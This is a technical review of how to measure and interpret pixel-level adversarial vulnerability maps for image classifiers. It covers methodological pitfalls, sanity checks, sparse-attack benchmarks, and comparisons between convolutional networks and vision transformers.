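Before an image reaches most classifiers, software resizes it, crops it and shifts or rescales its values, and an attack has to account for the resulting range. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, attacked three ImageNet classifiers. Inception v3 takes values from −1 to 1, while ResNet-50 and VGG19 take values from 0 to 255 with the mean of each colour channel subtracted. A PGD budget of 8 is a small change for the last two but four times the whole range for Inception v3, where the attack turned every photograph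 into noise. The noise images also fooled the other two networks every time, so the attack looked very strong. With the budget corrected to 8/127.5, only 19% of the attacked images fooled VGG19 and 14% fooled ResNet-50.

An error in the valid range of pixel values is harder to notice. On ResNet-50 and VGG19, PGD and the one-step attack lowered positive values by the full budget and raised negative ones by the same amount. With large budgets, the largest change stopped growing at 151.061, which is 255 minus a channel mean of 103.939. Lindqvist treats this pattern as an effect of preprocessing and uses it to detect attacked images, but a software setting would also explain it. If the attack assumes that valid values run from 0 to 1, it clips a value of 100 down to 1, and a budget of 8 then brings it back up to 92. The value falls by 8 whichever way the gradient points, so the perturbation depends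 mostly on each pixel's brightness and hardly at all on the classifier.

Two quick tests catch such errors. The first compares the signs of the changes with the original brightness. An attack that lowers every bright value and raises every dark one is probably clipping to the wrong range. The second modifies the classifier so that it first replaces a block of its input pixels with a constant. Those pixels can't affect the output, so every correct map gives them a score of exactly zero.

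Resizing and cropping also mean that a map of the classifier's input can't be read as a map of the stored file. A common procedure for ImageNet shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. For a square photograph, the crop discards 23% of the pixels, which therefore have zero vulnerability. If averaging shrinks a photograph from 1,024 pixels wide to 256, each stored pixel contributes one sixteenth of an input pixel, so turning it from black to white changes that input pixel by only 1/16 of its range.

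*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) notes that rescaling and JPEG compression can also remove part of a perturbation, and a one-pixel shift made the attacks on Hwang and colleagues' modified networks fail. If the map is meant to describe a deployed system, the mapmaker should save each attacked image in the format that system receives, run it through the whole pipeline and confirm that the answer is still wrong.

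### Repeating the measurement

A map from a single run may be partly due to chance, and repeating the attack with different random seeds shows how much. A stronger attack, with more steps or a different loss, can reveal gradient masking. Repeating the test with a different kind of attack shows whether the pattern in the map comes from the classifier or from the search method.

The result can depend heavily on the search method. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) ran three solvers on the same network and 100 MNIST images, each trying to change as few pixels as possible. They needed to change about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks with almost the same kind of limit on the total change. Judging by the example images, one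 attack concentrated its changes on the main object more than the other did on ordinary networks. This difference largely disappeared after adversarial training.

Two maps can be compared by their rank correlation and by the overlap of their top pixels. Spearman's rank correlation correlates the ranks of the two maps' scores, so it is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The overlap, measured by intersection over union, covers only the highest-scoring pixels, which are the ones an attacker would use. Agreement between explanation maps is often low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

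Noise limits how well two maps can agree. Suppose two runs of one method correlate at 0.64, and two runs of another at 0.81. Even if both methods measured the same underlying pattern, their maps would correlate at only about √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. A correlation of 0.70 between the methods would therefore be close to the limit. Averaging each map over several seeds would raise that limit.

Two maps can also look alike but rank individual pixels differently. In a hypothetical example, two methods each map the same 32 by 32 image, and both maps score all 400 pixels of a central 20 by 20 square higher than the 624 pixels around it. Within the square, the order of the pixels in one map is unrelated to their order in the other, and the same is true outside it.

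| Comparison | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, whole image | 0.71 | 0 if the maps are unrelated; 0.71 if they share only the bright square |
| Overlap of the top 200 pixels | 34% (101 shared) | 11% for any 200 pixels; 33% for 200 pixels from the square |
| Rank correlation inside the square | 0.01 | 0 |

Both maps rank the centre above the edge, but they disagree completely about which central pixels matter. The shared bright centre is enough to make the two pictures look alike, and the results for the whole image and for the top 200 pixels can suggest a match. If a share q of the pixels forms a bright zone in both maps and everything else is random, the expected rank correlation is 3q(1 − q), or 0.71 for this square. To find the right chance level for real maps, one can compare the first method's map of one image with the second method's maps of other images.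 Any agreement that remains comes from tendencies the methods share, such as marking the centre.

### Randomising the weights

A method can produce a stable, attractive map that has little to do with what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for this. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map each time. The second compares maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned.

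Plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same map after every weight was randomised. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also produced images very similar to some saliency maps.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the signs of the map's values were kept. In the main example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and a blank one, so the image's shapes appear in the map. Vulnerability maps usually discard signs, which makes this failure easy to miss.

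Later work showed that passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that maps of pure noise do very well, because the usual similarity measures rate two unrelated noise maps as about as different as possible. They also found that randomising only the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should not change completely. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did better than plain gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the drop in confidence.

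Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. This raised the similarity scores most for gradient-based methods, so some of their earlier success on the test had come from noise. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the map's entropy rises, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. None of the ten methods they tested this way was best on every task.

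The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. They built images that each combined two ImageNet pictures, only one of which determined the label. Maps from a network trained on this task marked the relevant picture, while maps from a random network marked both. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check.

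In *FedXCrop* (2026), SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, partly failed a test that randomises the network's weights. On 40 apple images from a crop-disease classifier, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the trained network's maps after the output layer and last block were randomised. The correlation fell to 0.32 after four more blocks were randomised, and was 0.26 for a fully random network. Randomising only the top layers would have suggested that the method ignores the weights, while testing only the fully random network might have hidden how much of the map comes from the image.

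For a vulnerability map, it is best to randomise every layer, repeat with several sets of random weights, and report the rank correlation of the absolute scores. A pattern that remains after randomisation is not always a mistake. A strided first layer creates a real grid of sensitive pixels even in a random network, so the grid is correct but is not evidence of what training did.

### The mask test

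The mask test checks whether the pixels ranked highest really are the ones that matter to an attack. It works as follows:

1. Choose several mask sizes, such as p = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50% of the pixels.
2. For each p, attack only the top p% of pixels in each image's map, leave the others at their original values, and record the classifier's accuracy.
3. Do the same with the bottom p%.
4. Do the same with a random p%, averaged over several random choices.
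5. Plot accuracy against p for all three.

The three curves start at the accuracy without an attack and meet again at p = 100%, where every mask covers the whole image, so the result of the check is their order between those two points.

| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Top lowest, random in the middle, bottom highest | The map ranks pixels usefully |
| Top close to random, bottom much higher | The map finds harmless pixels but not the most vulnerable ones |
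| Top much lower, bottom close to random | The map finds a few important pixels and orders the rest poorly |
| All three close together near zero accuracy | The attack is so strong that any pixels will do; lower the budget |
| All three close together at high accuracy | The attack is too weak to test the map |
| All three close together at intermediate accuracy | The map carries no information about this attack |
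| Top above random | The ranking is reversed, or the gradient behind it is misleading |

The random curve is essential. Hwang and colleagues left it out, as does a related test in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), which removes the most and least salient pixels and reports the difference between the two effects. That difference can be large either because the most salient pixels matter a lot or because the least salient ones, perhaps a plain background, matter very little.

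Randomly scattered pixels are not always a fair baseline, because a map's top-ranked pixels usually form clusters and, in photographs, tend to lie near the centre. It also helps to compare the map with that of another image, which has realistic clusters in the wrong places, and with a plain disc in the centre. If attacking the disc does as much damage as attacking the map's top-ranked pixels, there was no need to compute the map.

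#### Cutting the attack or recomputing it

The simplest version of the test attacks the whole image once, keeps the changes inside the mask and discards the rest. This tests how much that perturbation depends on the chosen pixels, but it understates what an attacker could do with them, because the discarded changes used part of the budget and the remaining ones were chosen to work alongside them. *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022) uses the weakness of partial perturbations as a defence by hiding random parts of the input from the classifier.

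For a linear classifier with a limit on the L2 size of the attack, we can calculate how much damage is lost by keeping only the part of a dense attack inside a mask. Suppose the pixels inside the mask hold a share s of the sum of the squared weights, and no pixel reaches the end of its range. A dense attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the part inside the mask does a share s of the full damage. Rerunning the attack with the whole budget inside the mask does √s of the full damage. With s = 0.25, the cut attack does a quarter of the full damage and the rerun attack does half.

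With an L-infinity limit, the two versions are identical for a linear classifier, because each pixel already moves as far as it can. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, changing pixels a and c with a budget of 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.7 in both versions. In a deep network, recomputing can help because the best change to one pixel depends on the others.

Recomputing the attack is therefore the better test of vulnerability, but only if it is also recomputed for every baseline. This is because a new search can make up for a poor choice of pixels.

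### Reference attacks that change few pixels

A map meant to show where a few large changes would do the most harm also needs to be compared with an attack that chooses its own pixels. If the attack fools the classifier on 90% of images when it can change 20 pixels of its choice, but on only 30% when it is limited to the map's top 20, the map has missed better choices.

The usual reference is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of sparse PGD, which uses gradients to adjust both the choice of pixels and their colours. The third, Sparse-RS, swaps randomly chosen pixels in and out and keeps a swap only if it lowers the margin or a similar measure. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two ideas in a single attack, GRS. It favours pixels with large predicted effects, sets each new pixel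 to the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate, and keeps the change only if the measured margin falls.

Another kind of attack looks for the smallest number of changes. Counting is not something gradient descent can follow, so *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth formula:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a change that is large compared with √σ. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The sum is over colour values, so a pixel with large changes in all three channels counts as about three.

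The next table gives the share of images still classified correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Each changed pixel could take any colour. The sparse PGD column shows the better of its two versions.

| Classifier | Pixels changed | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 61.1% |
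| ResNet-18, trained on sparse attacks (sTRADES), CIFAR-10 | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard, ImageNet | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
| XCiT-S12, adversarially trained, ImageNet | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 58.6% |

Changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, is enough to defeat the standard ResNet-50 on nearly every image. In the second row, relying on sparse PGD alone would make the classifier look 22 points more robust than it is under GRS. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of 18 main comparisons, and it used less computation. However, it was clearly weaker in the remaining comparison, and it needs gradients. Running both attacks is still the safest choice.

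GreedyPixel's results are relevant to checking maps because it follows an order of pixels fixed by the gradient at the original image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tests such rankings directly. It stops its search partway, changes each remaining pixel in turn, and compares the measured change in margin with the gradient multiplied by how far the pixel could still move. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was 0.06 to 0.12. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks, the ranking was reversed.

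The prediction fails because moving a pixel across its full range is a large change. The error can be as large as λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel moves. The order of two pixels is certain only if their predicted effects differ by more than the sum of their possible errors. These measurements come from images that the search had already altered, so a map of the original image could be more or less accurate. A mapmaker can check this by changing a few hundred pixels in each of several images and computing the same correlation.

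### How many images

A success rate measured on a sample of images has a margin of error. Near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. If an attack fails on all 100 images, its true success rate could still be about 3%.

Testing two masks or two attacks on the same images gives a much more precise comparison, because only the images on which their results differ affect it. Of 2,000 images tested on the CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks, GRS broke 100 that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 33 that GRS missed. GRS's success rate was therefore 3.35 percentage points higher, with an interval of about ±1.1. Treating the results as separate samples would widen the interval to ±3.0. The same researchers used McNemar's test, which is computed directly from the two counts of differing images.

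Using the same images for the top and random curves saves computing time in a mask test. When both curves are near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between them requires about 1,600 images per curve if each curve uses separate images. If both use the same images and the outcome differs on 15% of them, about 470 images are enough.

The seed adds a smaller uncertainty. Over three seeds, GRS's results on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points. The 1,024 pixels of one CIFAR-10 map are not independent, so the sample size for a correlation between maps is the number of images, and the confidence interval should come from resampling whole images. Images used to build an average map or tune an attack should not reappear in the test. The GRS experiments kept the two sets separate.

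### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for explanation maps, on the grounds that a heat map has meaning only together with the assumptions that produced it. A report on pixel vulnerability should state at least the following:

- The model: its architecture, weights, training method, and accuracy on the test images without an attack.
- The preprocessing: resizing, cropping, the range of values at each stage, and whether the map refers to the stored image or the classifier's input.
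- The budget: the type of limit, its size on a stated scale such as 0 to 1, and whether attacked values stay in the valid range and survive rounding to 8 bits.
- The attack or measure: the loss or margin, number of steps, restarts and seeds, the target class if there is one, and whether the mask test cut the perturbation or recomputed it.
- The images: how many, how they were chosen, whether the classifier got them right beforehand, and confidence intervals for the results.
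- The handling of colour channels: whether the score is a sum, mean or maximum, whether it keeps signs, and whether a pixel budget counts pixels or single colour values. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has separate modes for values, pixels and groups of pixels, and their counts are not interchangeable.
- The averaging: over which images, seeds or patch positions, whether images without any vulnerable pixel are included, and any smoothing or rescaling of the picture.
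- The baselines: random pixels, a centred disc or another image's map, a network with random weights, and, for patches, a plain patch of the same size.

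## What the spatial patterns reveal about a classifier

A map can pass all these checks and still mislead its reader. Suppose the vulnerable pixels in photographs of dogs cluster around the head, near the centre of the frame. The classifier may recognise dogs by their heads, or its layers may give central pixels more influence whatever the picture contains. It may also have learned to depend on the centre because dogs usually appear there in the training set. All three explanations predict the same map for an ordinary photograph, so choosing between them takes an experiment in which their predictions differ.

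### Objects and backgrounds

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, ran the one-pixel attack on each image three times: on the whole image, on the foreground object only, and on the background only. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and 420 ImageNet images. They separated object from background with segmentation programs and checked the outlines by eye.

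| Network and images | Success anywhere | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.19% | 10.71% | 6.90% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 3.81% | 3.81% | 1.43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.57% | 3.10% | 0.95% |

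The attack loses few of its successes when confined to the object, but when confined to the background it loses more than half on every network except AlexNet, where it loses 38%. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the foreground is more vulnerable because it carries more meaning. The ImageNet rates of 3.10% and 0.95% represent only 13 and 4 of 420 images.

Every pixel is in either the foreground or the background, so the three success rates also show how often an image is vulnerable in both regions. On CIFAR-10, the attack on VGG16 succeeded on 217 images when it could use any pixel, 208 when limited to the foreground and 91 when limited to the background. If the search missed nothing, 82 images had vulnerable pixels in both regions, 126 only in the foreground and 9 only in the background. Vulnerable background pixels are therefore fairly common, but most images that have them also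 have vulnerable foreground pixels.

The experiment does not correct for the size of each region. A larger region contains more pixels that might be vulnerable, and more of the search's candidates land in it. The attack's first 400 candidates cover the whole image evenly, but the program restores every pixel outside the permitted region before it runs the classifier, so candidates that land outside have no effect. Successful attacks on ResNet-50 needed only about one round of the search on average, so they depended heavily on how many of those early candidates landed in the permitted region.

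By a rough calculation, if every pixel had the same independent chance of being vulnerable, the foreground would have to be 2.7 times as large as the background, or 73% of the image, to produce the VGG16 rates on CIFAR-10. Vulnerability varies a lot between images, however, so the foreground would have to be even larger. If only 44% of images could have a vulnerable pixel at all, it would have to be more than five times as large as the background. Size could account for much of the gap between the foreground and background rates where the object nearly fills the frame, but probably not for all of it.

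One could settle the question by scanning every position with the eight extreme colours and dividing the number of vulnerable pixels in each region by the region's size. As a control, one could replace the object's outline with one from a different image. If the density of vulnerable pixels is as high inside the borrowed outline as inside the real one, it mostly reflects closeness to the middle of the frame rather than the object.

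Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did take size into account, though they added random noise instead of running an attack. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They then added noise of seven strengths to the object or to the background and measured the classifier's accuracy in each case, a_fg and a_bg. Their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

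RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A classifier with 60% accuracy under foreground noise and 80% under background noise scores 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

Classifiers were more sensitive to noise in the foreground than in the background on average, and the results were similar when the noise had the same total L2 size in both regions. The difference depended strongly on the class. Foreground sensitivity was low for ships and birds, and background noise often harmed their classification more than noise on the object, perhaps because sea and sky help identify them.

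#### What a vulnerable background means

A vulnerable background may mean that the classifier uses the surroundings as evidence. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that classifiers depend on backgrounds even when the object is clearly visible, and that maliciously chosen backgrounds could fool them on 87.5% of images.

Vulnerability in the background may also mean only that an attacker has room to change pixels there. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg et al. (2019) limited an attack to small changes in background pixels. Accuracy fell from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST. The background of an MNIST digit is plain black and offers no clues about context, but the absence of ink is part of the digit's shape. An attacker who brightens the gap at the top of a "4" can turn it into something like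 a "9".

Replacing the whole background with one from another photograph tests whether a classifier relies on the background or is only vulnerable to attack there. If its answer stays the same across many such replacements but changing a few chosen background pixels still flips it, the background is vulnerable even though the classifier doesn't rely on it.

### Neighbouring pixels and the centre

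The vulnerable pixels in a map usually form clumps. Vargas and Su (2019) measured this in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* by attacking 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then applied each successful change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, chosen at random, and separately to a random pixel anywhere in the image.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, adjacent pixel | Same change, random pixel |
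|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The last two columns are shares of the successful attacks (2,934 for LeNet and 1,638 for ResNet). These shares understate how vulnerable the neighbours are, because Vargas and Su did not search for a better colour at the new position.

To follow the change through the network, they introduced propagation maps. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, one for each of its filters, and a propagation map compares those stacks for the original image and the attacked one. At each position in layer i it records

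PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢₖ − FMᵢₖ(attacked)|

where k runs over the filters. A second version takes the average over the filters instead of the maximum. The formulas of 2019 leave out the absolute value, so a unit whose output rose would count as negative and could cancel one whose output fell. Vargas and Su (2020), the workshop version of the paper, includes it.

In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference in the feature maps began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map. But some failed attacks spread just as far. One lowered the confidence in the correct class from 99% to 52%, and another, with a similar propagation map, lowered it only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks also looked much alike. Propagation maps show how far a change reaches, and a change can reach the whole last layer without favouring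 any wrong class.

Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than single pixels or units. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. They argue that two neighbouring pixels lie in the same receptive fields, so changing either has the same effect on the convolution.

That last step is wrong, because a unit applies different filter weights to neighbouring pixels. Take a one-dimensional filter with weights 1, −2 and 1. Raising pixel 5 by 1 changes the outputs at positions 4, 5 and 6 by 1, −2 and 1. Raising pixel 6 instead changes the outputs at positions 5, 6 and 7 by the same amounts. The output at position 5 falls by 2 in the first case but rises by 1 in the second. The pattern of changes is the same but has moved one step along, and later pooling layers can remove much of the effect of such a small shift.

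This can't be the whole explanation. The filter has the same weights everywhere, so a change to a distant pixel would produce the same pattern, yet random pixels rarely worked. The difference must lie in the surroundings. Adjacent pixels usually have similar colours and belong to the same part of the object, so the change combines with similar activity in the network. The similar rates for the two networks, which Vargas and Su count as support for their claim, also support this explanation, because a shallow LeNet and a deep ResNet have very different receptive fields but classify the same pictures.

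The random pixels were also a weak baseline, since many of them land in the corners. Successful attacks were concentrated near the centre of the image and failed ones lay further out, but CIFAR-10 objects also sit near the centre. A fairer test would compare the adjacent pixel with a more distant one in the same object, at the same distance from the centre of the image. Measuring success for pairs of pixels 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels apart, separately for pairs that cross the object's outline and pairs that don't, would show whether the clumps end where the content changes or at a fixed distance set by the network.

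The network itself can also favour the centre. In a layer with 3 by 3 filters, a stride of one and a one-pixel border of zeros, an interior pixel falls under nine filter positions and a corner pixel under only four.

### Standard and adversarially trained classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient maps of four standard ImageNet classifiers with those of four adversarially trained ones. Each group contains two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). The map gives each colour value the sign of its loss gradient (+1 or −1) if the gradient's magnitude exceeds 0.00001, and 0 otherwise.

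The standard classifiers' maps looked like scattered noise, while those of the adversarially trained classifiers concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture. The cosine similarity between maps, averaged over 100 images, was near zero for any pair that included a standard classifier and positive for pairs of adversarially trained ones. Because the maps are signed, the positive similarity can't come merely from both maps having large values near the centre. If their signs were unrelated, agreements and disagreements would cancel out and the similarity would be about zero.

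The visual contrast is less certain because it partly depends on the fixed threshold. Adversarially trained classifiers have gradients much closer to zero, so a threshold that removes most of their pixels may remove hardly any of a standard classifier's. The loss gradient also depends on the classifier's confidence, which affects the comparison. Marking the top 10% of pixels in each map, ranked by the gradient of the margin, would make the maps of the two kinds of classifier comparable.

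A map that concentrates on the object does not prove that the classifier does not use the rest of the image. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the foreground. Both results can hold, because the map measures the effect of tiny changes to the original image, while Moayeri and colleagues used heavy random noise. Together, the two results rule out the claim that adversarial training makes a classifier rely only on the object.

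The shared pattern does affect attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made PGD perturbations with a budget of 4/255 on one classifier and tested them on others, using only images that every classifier already classified correctly. Perturbations made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled it every time but fooled the other three standard classifiers on only 1.4% to 3.6% of images. Between adversarially trained classifiers, the rates were 1.4% to 13.6%, averaging 5.8%. The gain is larger than these rates suggest, because even direct attacks fooled the adversarially trained classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of images. On average, a transferred perturbation was 18% as successful as a direct attack.

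Architecture does not explain why perturbations made on one network also fool another. Perturbations made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and those made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. Perturbations transferred more often between adversarially trained networks with different architectures than between these two ResNet-50s.

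An attacker who can't see a private classifier could therefore develop attacks on a public one trained in a similar way. A defender who switches at random between several adversarially trained classifiers gets less protection than the number of classifiers suggests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend that defenders aim for classifiers that are weak in different places. Transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time, though, so the immediate danger is small, and most of the concern is about stronger attacks in future.

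The rates were much higher for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Attacks made through one purifier, DDIM, succeeded against eight others on 58.0% to 96.2% of images. All the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker knew, so part of the success may come from the shared classifier. The classifier can't account for all of it, because attacks made through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, on only 7.4% of images, while attacks made through DDIM fooled it on 63.6%.

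Similar maps and successful transfer occur together in these experiments, but this does not show that the shared pixels cause the transfer. A mask test could check this by keeping the perturbation only where two classifiers' maps agree, then only at an equal number of pixels where they disagree, and comparing the damage to the second classifier.

### The prediction at each place

Most modern image classifiers end in the same way. The last layer produces a coarse grid of feature vectors, 7 by 7 for a ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 inputs. The network averages these vectors, a step called global average pooling, and a linear function turns the average into class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that a linear function of an average equals the average of the function:

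z = (1/N) Σ z(u, v)

Here z(u, v) is the set of class scores that the same function gives for grid cell (u, v) alone, and N is the number of cells. The cell scores therefore show exactly how much each cell contributes to the image's score, and computing them requires no retraining. The image's margin against any particular wrong class is likewise the average of the cells' margins against that class.

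Karjauv ran a 20-step PGD attack to make a classifier predict "sombrero". As the attack went on, the prediction changed to "sombrero" in more and more cells, until these outweighed the cells where the prediction was still correct. This is one example image, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

The network averages the cells' scores rather than counting their votes, so the number of flipped cells doesn't determine the result. Suppose all 49 cells start with a margin of 2. An attack can flip the prediction by lowering 25 cells to −2, which brings the average to −0.04, or by lowering just 7 cells to −13, which brings it to −0.14. A map of local margins shows the difference between these attacks, which a map of local labels mostly hides.

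Unlike propagation maps, cell scores count a change only to the extent that it raises or lowers a class score. The pixels that flip a cell may not lie directly under it, because receptive fields overlap in convolutional networks and transformers mix information from the whole image. To trace a flipped cell back to pixels, one can compute the gradient of that cell's margin, or restore the original pixels under the cell and see whether its prediction recovers.

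Covering the object with a plain mask is a riskier way to test what each cell depends on, because the mask itself can change the labels. In a photograph of a spider on its web, a ResNet-50 labelled the web cells "spider web". When a mask hid the spider, several of those labels changed to "garden spider". When Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator instead, they went back to "spider web". Putting the same mask on this spiderless picture produced "garden spider" again, so the mask had caused the change.

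### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Cell scores show a clear difference between the two kinds of network. Karjauv counted the images in which at least one background cell predicted the object's class, first with the object visible and then with it covered.

| Classifier | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 55.3% | 24.6% |
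| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT (convolution and attention) | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the networks with attention, most of the background's evidence for the class disappears when the object is removed. Attention lets all parts of the image exchange information, so the background cells had been carrying evidence about the object. A heat map of such cells can make a transformer seem to rely on the background when it mainly relies on the object.

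*Patch-Fool* (2022) provides the most direct comparison of small attacks. It attacked DeiT transformers and ResNets of similar size on 2,500 ImageNet images. The attack could change a fixed share of the image, but only within a limited number of the 16 by 16 pixel patches that a DeiT processes. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack. A share of 0.05% is about 25 pixels, and 0.5% is about 250.

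| Patches the attacker may use | DeiT-S, 0.05% | ResNet-50, 0.05% | DeiT-S, 0.5% | ResNet-50, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 57.0% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 48.0% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 65.7% | 38.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| All | 68.4% | 49.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The transformer is more robust when the changes are few or widely scattered, and the ResNet is more robust when they fill one or a few patches. The figures are upper limits on robustness because the search can miss attacks that would succeed. In the last row, ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 38.5% to 49.2%, even though an attacker who may use all the patches can do anything that one limited to 32 can do. The search must therefore have missed attacks on at least a tenth of the images.

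When the attacker replaced one whole patch, its position mattered less for DeiT-S, a transformer, than for ResNet-50. DeiT-S kept 7.4% accuracy when the patch was chosen at random and 6.3% under the best selection method, while ResNet-50 kept 31.6% and 24.0%. Choosing the patch by its average gradient was less effective against DeiT-S than choosing at random, leaving it with 11.7% accuracy. A gradient map can thus be a poor guide to where a transformer is weak against whole-patch attacks. Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, also found transformers weaker against single-patch attacks, by up to about 30 percentage points.

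*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests attacks on scattered pixels against one adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12, and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. When the attacker could change 20, 50 or 100 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, the transformer kept 42.9%, 23.4% and 11.7% accuracy against all the main attacks combined. The better ResNet-50 at each budget kept 16.9%, 6.1% and 2.9%. Different research groups trained these classifiers with different methods, so the transformer's attention may not be the reason for the gap.

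The order of robustness among architectures can reverse when networks of similar size are trained in the same way. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), three networks learned CIFAR-10 from images with a few attacked pixels. Against 20-pixel attacks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T kept 78.6% accuracy, a ResNet-18 variant 63.0% and the transformer Swin-T 58.9%. With a simpler training method, ConvNeXt-T kept 71.0%, Swin-T 43.2% and the ResNet-18 variant 31.0%, so Swin-T ranked second instead of last. Transformers also tend to do poorly on small datasets without pretraining on a larger one, which may explain part of Swin-T's result.

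These comparisons all use 20 pixels or more. Morshed and colleagues found no study that measured whether cutting the image into patches protects against a single-pixel attack, so that question is still open.

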